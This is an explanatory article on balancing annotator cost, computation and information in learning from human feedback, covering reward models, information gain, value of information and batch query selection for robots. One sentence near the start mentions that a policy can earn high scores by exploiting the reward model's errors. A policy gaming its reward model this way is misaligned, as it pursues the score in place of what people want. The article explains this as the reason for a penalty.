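# Balancing human time, computation and information when AI systems learn from human feedback

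## What a human answer costs and what it teaches

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems produce. Engineers use it where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, for example how a summary should read or how closely a robot should pass a person. Early applications were mostly control problems. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is now one of several stages in training language models.

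Collecting human answers takes time and money, so researchers have long tried to learn more from each answer by choosing questions carefully. In active learning, the system being trained chooses which items people should label. This takes computation, and it usually adds delay because a well-chosen question depends on the answers to earlier ones. A project that learns from people therefore uses annotator time and computation, and accepts delay, to get information about what people want. Clinical trials face much the same tradeoff, with patients in place of annotators.

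### From a choice to a trained model

People usually give feedback by comparing two outputs and saying which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source, and the person prefers that answer. Comparisons are attractive largely because people find it easier to judge two answers than to write a good one.

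The comparisons go into training a reward model, a model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Engineers commonly build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that produces a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(person picks A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

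If A and B have equal scores, the person picks A half the time. A lead of 1 point raises that to 73%, and a lead of 5 points to 99.3%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and comparisons alone cannot show whether an output is good in absolute terms. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of −log P over those choices (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

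The last step trains the policy, the system that produces the outputs (for a chatbot, the language model itself). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is an estimate and the policy can get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Some methods still need the comparisons but train the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model.

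### The price of one answer

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs around a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) uses $0.50 to $1.00 per human-labelled example and puts the computing cost per example three to five orders of magnitude lower. The calculations below use $0.50, the bottom of these ranges, and a higher cost would strengthen the case for choosing questions carefully.

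How long a human answer takes depends a good deal on how much the person has to read. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers at OpenAI timed people who worked on summaries of book passages. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, comparing two summaries of it 1.5 minutes, and writing a summary 4 minutes. Asking for three comparisons on the same passage cut the reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison, so each comparison took 2.3 minutes in total, compared with 6.5 for a written summary. However, a comparison yields less than one bit of information, while a written summary potentially yields thousands.

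### Measuring what an answer teaches

A bit is a unit of entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It equals one bit when the answers are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain. Information gain is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty once an answer arrives. If θ stands for whatever is unknown about the person's taste, then

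information gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer)]

The E denotes an average over the possible answers, which the formula needs because the learner has to pick the question before anyone has replied. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give an equivalent form that is often easier to compute:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)]

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the person's taste. A two-way comparison yields at most one bit, because the first term cannot exceed one bit.

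For example, a person might be equally likely to prefer brief or detailed answers, so the learner starts with one bit of uncertainty. The learner could ask the person to compare one of three pairs. The first is a two-line answer and a full-page answer, both correct, where the brief one scores 5 points higher if the person prefers brevity and 5 points lower if the person prefers detail. The second is two answers of nearly the same length, where the person's preference shifts the scores by only 0.2 points either way. The third is a sound answer and gibberish, which anyone would reject. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice, and the entropies follow from those probabilities.

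| Comparison | Chance of picking the first output, if the person likes brevity | Same, if the person likes detail | Entropy of the answer now (bits) | Entropy once taste is known (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines against a full page | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.000 | 0.058 | 0.942 |
| Nearly equal lengths | 55% | 45% | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Sound answer against gibberish | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0 |

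One answer comparing the two lines with the full page moves the learner from even odds to 99.3% confidence. Gaining as much from comparisons of nearly equal lengths would take more than 130 answers, and the annotator charges the same fee for every answer.

The nearly equal lengths show why uncertainty about the answer is a poor sign that a question is useful. The learner can't predict which output the person will pick, but the pick reveals little because it would be nearly random whatever the person's taste. Choudhury and colleagues give a similar example from 20 Questions, played to identify a famous person. In their example, asking whether the person is European yields 0.80 bits of information. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal yields only 0.01 bits, though the answer is almost as hard to predict. In their 20 Questions tests, choosing questions by information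 gain raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simply prompting a language model to ask. This strongly supports the measure for a game whose whole aim is to identify something unknown.

### Information that would change a decision

Most projects also aim to end up with a good policy, and some facts about a person's taste don't affect which policy is best. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated robot that collects food for someone. The robot has four moves and doesn't know what the person likes, but it can ask for ratings of a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could plausibly be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. A learner that asks only about those two foods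 needs two queries, while one that tries to get every rating right asks about all four.

Decision theorists of the 1960s already had a measure for this, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, credit it to Raiffa and Schlaifer and to Howard, and apply it to AI agents that must either ask the user something or get on with the task:

value of information = E[value of the best action after the answer] − value of the best action now

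The agent subtracts the cost of asking from this figure and asks the question with the largest positive result. If no result is positive, it stops asking and acts. A question is worth more when more is at stake. In the tests, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10. A question that raises the chance of being right from 60% to 70% is therefore worth 0.1 points in the animal game and 1 point in diagnosis, so if asking costs 0.2 points, the agent should ask only in diagnosis. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the cost of a question themselves, and in real use somebody would have to estimate the cost of interrupting the user.

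The example of the person who prefers either brief or detailed answers shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the system must choose one style, and scores 1 if it suits the person and 0 if it does not. Its expected score is 0.5 if it asks nothing, 0.993 after the person compares a two-line answer with a full-page one, and 0.55 after the person compares two answers of nearly equal length. The first comparison raises the expected score about ten times as much as the second, although it provides 130 times as much information.

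Information gain and reduction in expected loss can rank questions in opposite orders, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how much worse the choice based on information gain can be. The construction has two independent unknowns. Suppose one is a fair coin toss, the other has a 10% chance of coming out the unusual way, and a mistake about the second causes a hundred times as much loss. Learning the result of the coin toss yields 1 bit and learning the other yields 0.47 bits, so a learner that follows information gain asks about the coin. But resolving the other unknown reduces expected loss by twenty times as much, and that ratio grows without limit as mistakes about the coin are made to matter less.

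Tuisov also proves that when losses are bounded and depend only on the unknown in question, the value of an observation for an immediate decision is at most the largest possible loss times √(I/2), where I is the information gain in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). For the nearly equal lengths, this limit is just under 0.05, almost exactly what the question was worth. So a learner can safely discard questions that would provide very little information, but it can't assume that a question providing a lot is worth the money. Information gain equals decision value when the final task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Reward models are trained with that kind of penalty, so information gain is a natural guide for improving their predictions of people's choices and a looser one for improving the policy.

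A reward model often only has to predict which of two outputs is better, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) bases its rule for choosing which pairs to ask about on that. If the learner's estimate of the score difference between two outputs is a wide range that lies entirely above zero, the winner is already clear. If the range is narrower but includes zero, the winner is still uncertain, so the learner should ask the annotator about that pair. Several established methods consider only the width of the range and would ask about the first pair instead. On real preference datasets, Zhao and Jun's methods needed fewer labels than the ones they were compared against.

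### One question at a time, or many

In sequential selection, the learner asks one question, updates on the answer and then chooses the next, so each choice draws on all the earlier answers. The annotator waits while the learner computes, and ten thousand answers take ten thousand rounds. Batch selection chooses several questions before any of them is answered and updates once per batch. This takes far fewer rounds but risks collecting the same information more than once, so methods for building batches are designed to keep the questions varied. Random selection needs almost no computation, and all the questions can be sent in one round because none depends on an earlier answer. Zhao and Jun treat sequential selection as batch selection with batches of one, and regard larger batches as more realistic for large-scale labelling. Interim looks in clinical trials, which are planned analyses of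 the data before the trial ends, are a similar compromise.

### Adding up the bill

Suppose a project collects n answers. Each costs h in human time and s in selection cost, the computation and waiting that go into deciding what to ask. The project runs r rounds, and each round adds a delay d. Then

spending = n(h + s)

delay = r × d

A selection cost in dollars can include the computer's time and an annotator's wages while they wait. The calendar time the whole project loses belongs only in the second line, because including it in both would count it twice.

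The first line is in dollars and the second is in weeks, so they cannot be added until someone sets a price on a week. At a price of w per week, the total is n(h + s) + w × r × d. Tuisov does the equivalent in his general framework, using a price to put the cost of computation and the loss from a poor decision on one scale. A project without such a price can still fix one quantity and minimise the other, for instance by spending as little as possible within six weeks.

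Whether active learning is worth using depends heavily on w, the cost of a week of delay. Suppose 20,000 randomly chosen comparisons at $0.50 each would train a good enough reward model. They would cost $10,000 and arrive in one round of one week. Suppose active learning would need half as many comparisons, with an added selection cost of $0.05 each, over six weekly rounds. It would cost $5,500 and take six weeks. Active learning would therefore save $4,500 but take five extra weeks, so it is the better buy only if a week of delay costs the project less than $900. Most engineering teams cost more than that to keep waiting. The saving grows with the number of comparisons, but the delay need not. With fifty times as many comparisons and the same delay, active learning would save $225,000 and be the better buy if a week of delay cost less than $45,000.

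Large annotation contracts often run in rounds anyway. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers data weekly for six weeks. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches, an average of over 70,000 a batch. Since such schedules already include most of the delay, active learning adds only the time to update the learner and choose the next batch. Working in rounds also lets a developer collect comparisons of outputs from the newest version of its model, which Lambert considers important for effective training. As Meta's model improved, its newer outputs became harder to compare, and annotators rated a growing share of pairs as almost equally good.

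### The break-even rule

Let g be the data efficiency of a selection method, meaning how many times fewer answers it needs than random selection to reach the same performance. If random selection needs N answers, it costs N × h, since its selection cost is close to zero. The chosen questions number N/g and cost h + s each. Choosing saves money when

(N/g)(h + s) < N × h

Multiplying both sides by g/N gives h + s < g × h, and therefore

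s < h(g − 1)

Under this break-even rule, when h = $0.50, selection can cost up to 5 cents per answer if g is 1.1, 50 cents if g is 2, and $4.50 if g is 10. The other rows of the table apply the rule to a one-cent judgment by an AI model and a ten-dollar human answer.

| Cost of one answer (h) | Highest selection cost worth paying, g = 1.1 | g = 2 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.001 | $0.01 | $0.09 |
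| $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| $10.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 | $90.00 |

When selection is free, it saves a fraction 1 − 1/g of the bill, or 9%, 50% and 90% for the three efficiencies. On the $10,000 project, a g of 1.1 saves at most about $900, which would pay for only a little of an engineer's time to build the selection system.

*QUIVER* (2026), a method for learning a person's priorities among competing goals, uses a rule of the same form to choose between types of question. One type places 1.15 times as much burden on the person as the other, so the method uses it only when it offers at least 15% more information.

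The selection cost depends mostly on how many candidates the learner examines for each question it asks. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) treats scoring every possible question as too much computation and calculates the most informative one directly. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) timed several methods on text-labelling tasks. Random selection was the fastest, simple uncertainty scores added little time, and a method that weighed every pairing of item and annotator took much longer. As a rough example, if scoring one candidate costs $0.0005, a thousandth of the cost of a $0.50 answer, scoring a hundred for each question asked costs 5 cents. That equals the limit for g = 1.1 and is well below the limit for g = 2.

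So at ordinary human prices g usually matters more than s, but nobody knows g in advance. It varies with the task, the method and the target level of performance. It can also be close to 1, and at exactly 1 the rule allows a selection cost of zero. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, tested four selection strategies and found that none reliably beat random sampling.

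The rule also leaves out the cost of retraining the learner after each round, and it accounts for delay only if the price w includes it. *MCAL* (2020), a method for keeping the total cost of labelling down, models the retraining cost as proportional to B(B/δ + 1), where B is the final number of labels and δ is the batch size. With 10,000 labels, cutting the batch from 1,000 to 100 makes training about nine times as expensive. Smaller batches tend to raise g because the learner can adapt more often, so a project can improve its data efficiency and still cost more overall.

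The harm from biased samples is harder to quantify. A learner that picks its own questions collects a set unlike the requests people normally make, perhaps with too many close calls or odd cases. A reward model trained on that set may do worse on everyday requests than its efficiency on a chosen target suggests, and its accuracy on the chosen questions is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. Measuring its accuracy on everyday requests takes a separate set of randomly selected comparisons, which people must also answer, at h each.

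## A robot that asks ten questions at a time

In robotics, much of the burden of selecting questions is the time a person spends waiting. A robot shows someone two ways of doing a task, gets an answer, and then makes the person wait while it works out the next pair. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) timed an existing method on five simulated tasks and found that it took between 79 and 189 seconds to choose each question. They proposed choosing ten questions at a time instead. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) added a better way of building the batches and ran a larger set of simulations. Both studies use a very simple reward model, so readers can follow every step from one answer to the next question.

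### What the robot has to learn

A trajectory is a record of everything the robot does over a short period. People find it hard to give a trajectory a score, and hard to demonstrate a good one on an arm with many joints, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. In the Driver task, a simulated car shares a road with another car. Four numbers, called features, describe each trajectory: the distance to the closest lane, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to the other car. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

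R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The φs are features the researchers picked by hand, and the ws are weights for how much the person cares about each one. The robot only has to learn the weights. If ψ is the features of trajectory A minus those of trajectory B, the difference in reward is w·ψ, and the Bradley-Terry model turns that difference into the chance that the person picks A.

Suppose A is 2 units faster than B but passes 1 unit closer to the other car. Someone with a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.3 on distance would see a reward difference of 1.3 and pick A 79% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.9 would see a difference of −0.5 and pick A 38% of the time. If the robot starts by assigning equal probability to these two kinds of person and the user picks A, it should raise the probability of the first kind to 68%.

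In practice the robot considers all possible weights, not just two sets, and no simple formula describes the resulting belief. The studies therefore represent the belief with 1,000 sampled sets of weights. They draw the samples with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time on weights that fit the answers so far. Each sample represents a hypothetical person, and the robot estimates a question's information gain by working out how each of these 1,000 people would answer it. The gain is high if they disagree but each has a clear preference.

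The 2018 study instead used volume removal, which favors questions where either answer would rule out as much of the belief as possible. Two identical trajectories get the highest possible score on this criterion, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever the person's preferences. Asking about such a pair is the same mistake as asking about two answers of nearly equal length. Later work found cases where volume removal fails, and the 2024 study switched to information gain.

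### Why the person has to wait

The older one-at-a-time method designs each question from scratch by searching over all possible control inputs for the two trajectories. After every answer, the robot must sample its belief again and repeat the search. The Driver task has two controls and five time steps, so a pair of trajectories has 20 numbers to set. A robot arm called Fetch has seven controls and 19 time steps, which makes 266 numbers, and the search could not produce questions for it in a reasonable time.

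In the 2024 study, generating each question took an average of 36.4 seconds for Driver, 46.2 for Tosser (a machine that throws an object towards two baskets), 69.4 for Lunar Lander (a spacecraft) and 146.3 for Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot). Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the lab's summary of the work, calls these generation times "a huge limitation". Participants in an earlier user study had also complained about the speed.

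Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out a second drawback. Each question depends on all the earlier answers, so if ten people are available, nine of them have nothing to do.

### Why not ask the ten best questions?

The obvious way to save time is to score many candidate questions once and ask the ten with the highest scores. But similar questions have similar scores, so the top ten may all be nearly the same.

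In an example with only two features, the person's taste is a direction, like a compass bearing, because a consistent person's choices depend only on the ratio and signs of the two weights. Each question corresponds to a straight line through the centre of the compass, and the answer shows which side of the line the bearing is on. If every bearing is equally likely at the start, every possible question provides exactly one bit of information.

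Ten lines spaced 18 degrees apart cut the compass into 20 equal slices. The ten answers pick out one slice, which provides log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of information. If the lines are only half a degree apart, the last nine answers merely confirm the first one 97.5% of the time, and the batch provides 1.25 bits. A rule that scores each question separately gives both batches the same score.

A learner that sees each answer before choosing the next question can halve the remaining slice every time, so ten answers give it 10 bits. In this example, even the best possible first batch needs about 2.3 times as many questions as one-at-a-time selection to learn the same amount.

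Ideally the robot would ask the ten questions whose answers are jointly most informative. Biyik and colleagues start with 500,000 randomly generated candidates and keep the 200 with the highest individual information gain. That still leaves about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ possible sets of ten questions, each with 1,024 possible combinations of answers. A computer that checked a million sets a second would need about 700 years, so both studies use shortcuts.

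### Building a varied batch

Every shortcut except the simplest treats two questions as similar if their ψs are close, meaning that the trajectories in one pair differ in much the same way as those in the other.

**Greedy selection** takes the ten highest-scoring questions and ignores similarity.

**Medoid selection** groups the 200 candidate questions into ten clusters and picks the most central one from each. It uses an actual candidate instead of the cluster's average because the average may not match any pair of trajectories. A variant called boundary medoids first keeps only the candidates on the outer edge of the cloud of points, which tends to push the chosen questions further apart.

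**Successive elimination** finds the two candidates closest together and drops the less informative one. It repeats this 190 times, until ten are left.

**Determinantal point processes** (DPPs) are probability distributions over sets that favour sets whose members differ from one another. To use one, the robot fills in a table L with a row and a column for each candidate:

L_ij = q_i × S_ij × q_j

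Here q_i is the information gain of question i, and S_ij is the similarity of questions i and j. The similarity is 1 for identical questions and falls towards 0 as their ψs move apart. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to it. For two questions with similarity s, the determinant is

L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂² = q₁²q₂²(1 − s²)

The first factor rewards informative questions and the second penalises similar ones. If the two questions are identical, the determinant is zero, however informative they are.

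Suppose questions A and B each have an information gain of 0.9 bits and are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95. Question C has a gain of only 0.6 bits, but its similarity to A is 0.1.

| Pair | q₁²q₂² | 1 − s² | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.656 | 0.0975 | 0.064 |
| A and C | 0.292 | 0.99 | 0.289 |

Greedy selection would ask A and B. The DPP prefers A and C by a factor of about 4.5.

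Finding the set of ten with the largest determinant is also intractable, so Bıyık and colleagues build it up one question at a time, always adding the question that makes the determinant largest. Choosing ten questions out of 200 this way requires computing 1,955 determinants. Unlike successive elimination, the method has settings that need tuning, including how quickly similarity falls off with distance and how much weight to give informativeness relative to variety. In his thesis, Bıyık tuned them using 100 extra simulated reward functions, while the 2024 study used rules of thumb.

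Bıyık also gives a theoretical guarantee for the volume removal criterion, but it is weak. Choosing the single best question each time is guaranteed to rule out at least 95% as much of the belief as the best possible one-at-a-time strategy, but it may need about 3 times as many questions to do so. Batches of ten may need about 30 times as many, because the proof pessimistically assumes that the robot learns nothing from nine of the questions in every batch. The guarantee is the same for greedy selection, successive elimination and DPPs, so it can't help in choosing between them.

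### How the methods compared

For each of the five tasks, Biyik and colleagues generated 100 random sets of true weights and simulated a person who always answered according to those weights. With each method, the robot asked six batches of ten questions, or nine batches for Lunar Lander, which has six weights to learn instead of three or four. The score was the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the robot's estimate, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

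The overall ranking, from best to worst, was:

1. DPP
2. Successive elimination
3. Simulated annealing
4. Boundary medoids
5. Medoids
6. Greedy selection

The researchers also used simulated annealing, a general-purpose random search, to look directly for the jointly most informative batch, and limited its running time to that of the slowest other batch method. It came third, so with this much computing time, a good rule of thumb worked better than searching directly for the best batch. The DPP was significantly better than every other method in four of the five tasks, and successive elimination won on Lunar Lander. Greedy selection came last, as the compass example suggests it would.

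All the batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per question, averaged over a batch of ten. The person therefore waits about half a minute and then answers ten questions without a break. For Driver, the DPP took 3.28 seconds per question, so it produced ten questions in slightly less time than the older method needed for one.

Biyik and colleagues also plotted how much each method had learned after four minutes, and the DPP did clearly better than both one-at-a-time and random selection. But the plot makes batching look better than it would with real people, because the simulated people took no time to answer. In four minutes of computation alone, the one-at-a-time method asks six Driver questions and the DPP asks about 70.

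### How fair is the timing comparison?

Both papers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the batch methods picked questions from a pool the researchers had generated in advance, while the one-at-a-time method designed each question from scratch. Biyik and colleagues argue that batching would still be faster on equal terms, because it samples the belief and scores the pool once every ten questions instead of once per question.

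The paper's timings allow a rough correction to the reported speed-ups. Greedy selection takes about 30 seconds per batch, nearly all of it spent sampling the belief and scoring the pool. A one-at-a-time learner using the same pool would have to repeat that work for each question, so it would take about 30 seconds per question whatever the task. On this estimate, batching is roughly ten times as fast, because each batch contains ten questions. This is close to the 11-fold speed-up reported for Driver. The speed-up reported for Swimmer is more than 40-fold, but most of it seems to come from using a pool rather than from batching.

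The pool also affects the quality of the questions. On Lunar Lander and Tosser, the one-at-a-time method learned poorly, apparently because its search got stuck on mediocre questions. The researchers expect that this method would need fewer questions than the DPP if it chose from the pool, but they considered this too slow to run.

### Ten people answer the questions

Bıyık and Sadigh also tested successive elimination with ten people who had never used the simulators. Each person answered 150 questions for Driver and 150 for Tosser, in batches of ten. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable results on Tosser. At the speeds measured in 2018, a person answering 70 Driver questions would have waited an hour and a half with the one-at-a-time method and about six and a half minutes with batches.

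The study had no group that answered random or one-at-a-time questions, so it doesn't measure how many more or fewer answers batching needs from real people. It does show that the method can handle real, somewhat inconsistent answers, and how much people's tastes can differ. Most participants wanted similar driving, but one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another would accept some collisions, which they regarded as near misses, to keep up speed. In the Tosser task, where people could choose their own target, three of the ten preferred the nearer basket.

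### When is it worth asking more questions?

Batching reduces the wait before each question but needs more questions. Which effect is larger depends on how long people take to answer. If an answer takes a seconds, the Driver figures mean that each question uses 36.4 + a seconds of the person's time with one-at-a-time selection and 3.3 + a seconds with batches. Batching saves time overall if it needs fewer than

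(36.4 + a) / (3.3 + a)

times as many questions. This is the break-even rule again, with waiting as the selection cost. The answer times in this table are assumptions, not measurements from the studies.

| Assumed time to answer | Time per question, one at a time | Time per question, in batches | Batching wins if it needs fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 46.4 s | 13.3 s | 3.5 times as many questions |
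| 1 minute | 96.4 s | 63.3 s | 1.5 times as many |
| 5 minutes | 336.4 s | 303.3 s | 1.11 times as many |

Someone might take ten seconds to compare two short clips of a car. Batching then saves time even if it needs more than three times as many questions. Comparing two long documents might take closer to five minutes. The wait is then only a small part of the total time, so batching saves time only if it needs at most 11% more questions. In the compass example, the first batch needed 2.3 times as many questions. With that multiple and the Driver timings, batching would save time only if people answered in less than about 22 seconds.

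When a person answers slowly, the computer can also eliminate the wait by searching for the next question while the person is still deciding. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so the computer can prepare the best next question for each. Two 36-second searches would finish long before a five-minute answer, so selecting questions one at a time would involve no waiting.

Batching saves much more time when several annotators can answer at once. Suppose ten people share the same tastes and each takes five minutes to answer a question. Choosing questions one at a time collects ten answers in 56 minutes. A batch of ten takes 33 seconds to build and five minutes to answer, so the ten answers arrive in about five and a half minutes. Batching therefore takes less elapsed time even if it needs about ten times as many questions.

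Parallel annotators make batching much faster, but they don't lower the wage bill unless they have other work to do between batches. If all ten people wait 33 seconds for each batch, the paid waiting time per answer is 33 seconds, almost the same as before, and each extra question takes another five minutes of someone's time. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also favour batching for its speed. Their algorithm collects batches of trajectory pairs and uses the statistical theory of experimental design to decide which pairs to ask about, so that many people can give feedback at once.

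Sharing questions among several people only makes sense if they want roughly the same thing. If they are aiming for different baskets, averaging their answers could produce a robot that suits none of them. The batch size also doesn't have to stay at ten. Both studies suggest starting with smaller batches, because the early answers are the most informative.

### Reward models with thousands of weights

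Choosing questions by information gain is still standard in robotics. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it to learn reward weights, and adds a model of which features the person pays attention to in each question. Researchers have become less satisfied with choosing from a fixed pool of questions. *CRED* (2026) argues that fixed pools limit the variety of questions and scale badly to long tasks, so it generates new questions instead. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* also works without a pool, and one of its tests is tuning a robot's controller.

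Representing the robot's belief about the reward is a harder problem. A thousand samples can cover a reward with three to six weights quite well, but even a small neural network has thousands of weights. Engineers usually train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same answers instead and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. With five networks, they have to train five times for every new answer.

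Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce this cost by tracking uncertainty in only a small part of the network's range of possible weights. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on eight answers and records how its weights move. From those movements it extracts 200 directions, and from then on it changes the weights only along these:

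θ = θ* + Az

Here θ is the full set of weights, θ* is their value after the brief training, A contains the 200 directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers giving the distance to move along each direction. The belief about z is a bell curve in 200 dimensions. Describing it takes a 200 × 200 table, which has 40,000 entries. The same table for all the weights in a 5,000-weight network would have 25 million entries.

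An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating something from a stream of noisy measurements, updates this belief after each answer. It compares the answer with the probability that the reward model gave it, and changes the belief more when the answer was more surprising and when the model was less certain beforehand. The update uses only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble has to train again on all the earlier ones. The learner can then sample 100 reward models with little computation and use them to calculate the information gain of each candidate question.

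Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, asking 60 questions per task from a pool of 150,000. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and learned the simulated preferences better. As in the earlier studies, the main timing comparison favoured the new method, because the ensemble retrained on all the data after each answer. But when they cut the ensemble's training to match the computation PreferenceEKF used, the ensemble failed to learn.

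The results for active learning itself were less impressive. Zhou and Biyik summarised each learning curve by the normalised area under it. For the ensemble, choosing questions by information gain raised this figure by 0.12 compared with random selection. For PreferenceEKF, the improvement was only 0.01 and not statistically significant. When both methods used chosen questions, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, so it would probably still have beaten that ensemble if its own questions had been random. A better way of learning from the answers made most of the careful choice of questions unnecessary. Choosing the questions also lengthened PreferenceEKF's running time from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes, and with a data efficiency so close to 1, there is little saving to offset that.

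Most of these tests used simulated answers. When Zhou and Biyik switched to crowdsourced labels from real people, none of the five methods they tried did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They suspect the annotators had conflicting tastes, which a single bell curve can't represent. If so, this is a problem for parallel annotation in general, because batching saves the most time when many people answer at once.

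Reward models that predicted preferences clearly more accurately also did not lead to better robots in these tests. Policies trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well.

Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their approach would work for reward models as large as modern language models. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty in language reward models and found that none was best across model sizes and datasets, and that the choice of initial pretrained model mattered most.

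## Questions that take different amounts of human time

So far, we have assumed that every answer takes the same amount of human time. In practice, one comparison may take ten seconds and the next five minutes, so the method that needs the fewest answers can still take the most human time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied an early version of this problem in *Asking Easy Questions*, using robots that learn from comparisons of trajectories.

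### Questions people can answer

The paper's example is a household robot that doesn't know how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, the robot could ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the speeds, but nobody can tell the two movements apart. Volume removal, the criterion in the 2018 batch study, tends to produce questions like this.

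Choosing questions by their information gain avoids ones that are hard for the person to answer, without an extra term for ease, because information gain is high only when the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

In simulations of four tasks, with 100 random sets of preferences, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers than volume removal. It led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than asking random questions. Adding an "about equal" option, which the simulated users chose 46% of the time when two trajectories were equally good, reduced wrong answers further.

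They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real Fetch robot arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier than the volume-removal ones, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions. The ease ratings don't measure how many minutes the easier questions saved.

### Putting a price on each question

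Bıyık and colleagues also gave each question Q a cost c(Q), which the robot subtracts:

score = information gain − c(Q)

The penalty for asking a question could reflect how long the person takes to answer, or how many similar questions they have already seen. It has to be in bits, so someone must decide how many bits a second of the person's time is worth. That choice can change which question looks best, as in this made-up example.

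| Price of one second | Score of a quick question (0.3 bits, 10 seconds) | Score of a slow question (0.9 bits, 60 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 bits | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 bits | 0.10 | −0.30 |

At the lower price, the robot asks the slow question. But if the person has a fixed ten minutes, they could answer either 60 quick questions or 10 slow ones. If later answers were as informative as the first, the quick questions would give 18 bits and the slow ones 9, so bits per second is a better guide when the person's time is fixed.

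The robot stops asking when even the best available question has a negative score. Dong and colleagues' rule for AI agents has the same form, but measures how much an answer improves decisions instead of how many bits of information it provides. The argument for stopping is that answers overlap, so earlier ones leave less, on average, for later ones to reveal. If every question has a negative score now, any series of further questions would have a negative total score.

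This proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance, and a robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes do better by continuing. Suppose a person throws into either the left or the right basket and likes either high or low throws, with all four combinations equally likely. Asking which basket they use provides 1 bit, with a penalty of 1.05 for the person's time. Asking whether they want high throws into the left basket provides only 0.81 bits, because anyone who uses the right basket will say no, and the penalty is 0.85. Each penalty exceeds the information gained, so a robot following the rule would stop. But once the robot knows the basket, asking whether the person wants high throws into it provides a full bit. Together the two questions provide 2 bits, which exceeds their total penalty of 1.90.

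In simulations, the rule stopped close to the best point. The main test assigned lower costs to questions whose trajectories differed mostly in one feature, which should be easier to interpret, and another test assigned every question the same cost. Neither test used measured answer times.

### What a quick answer reveals

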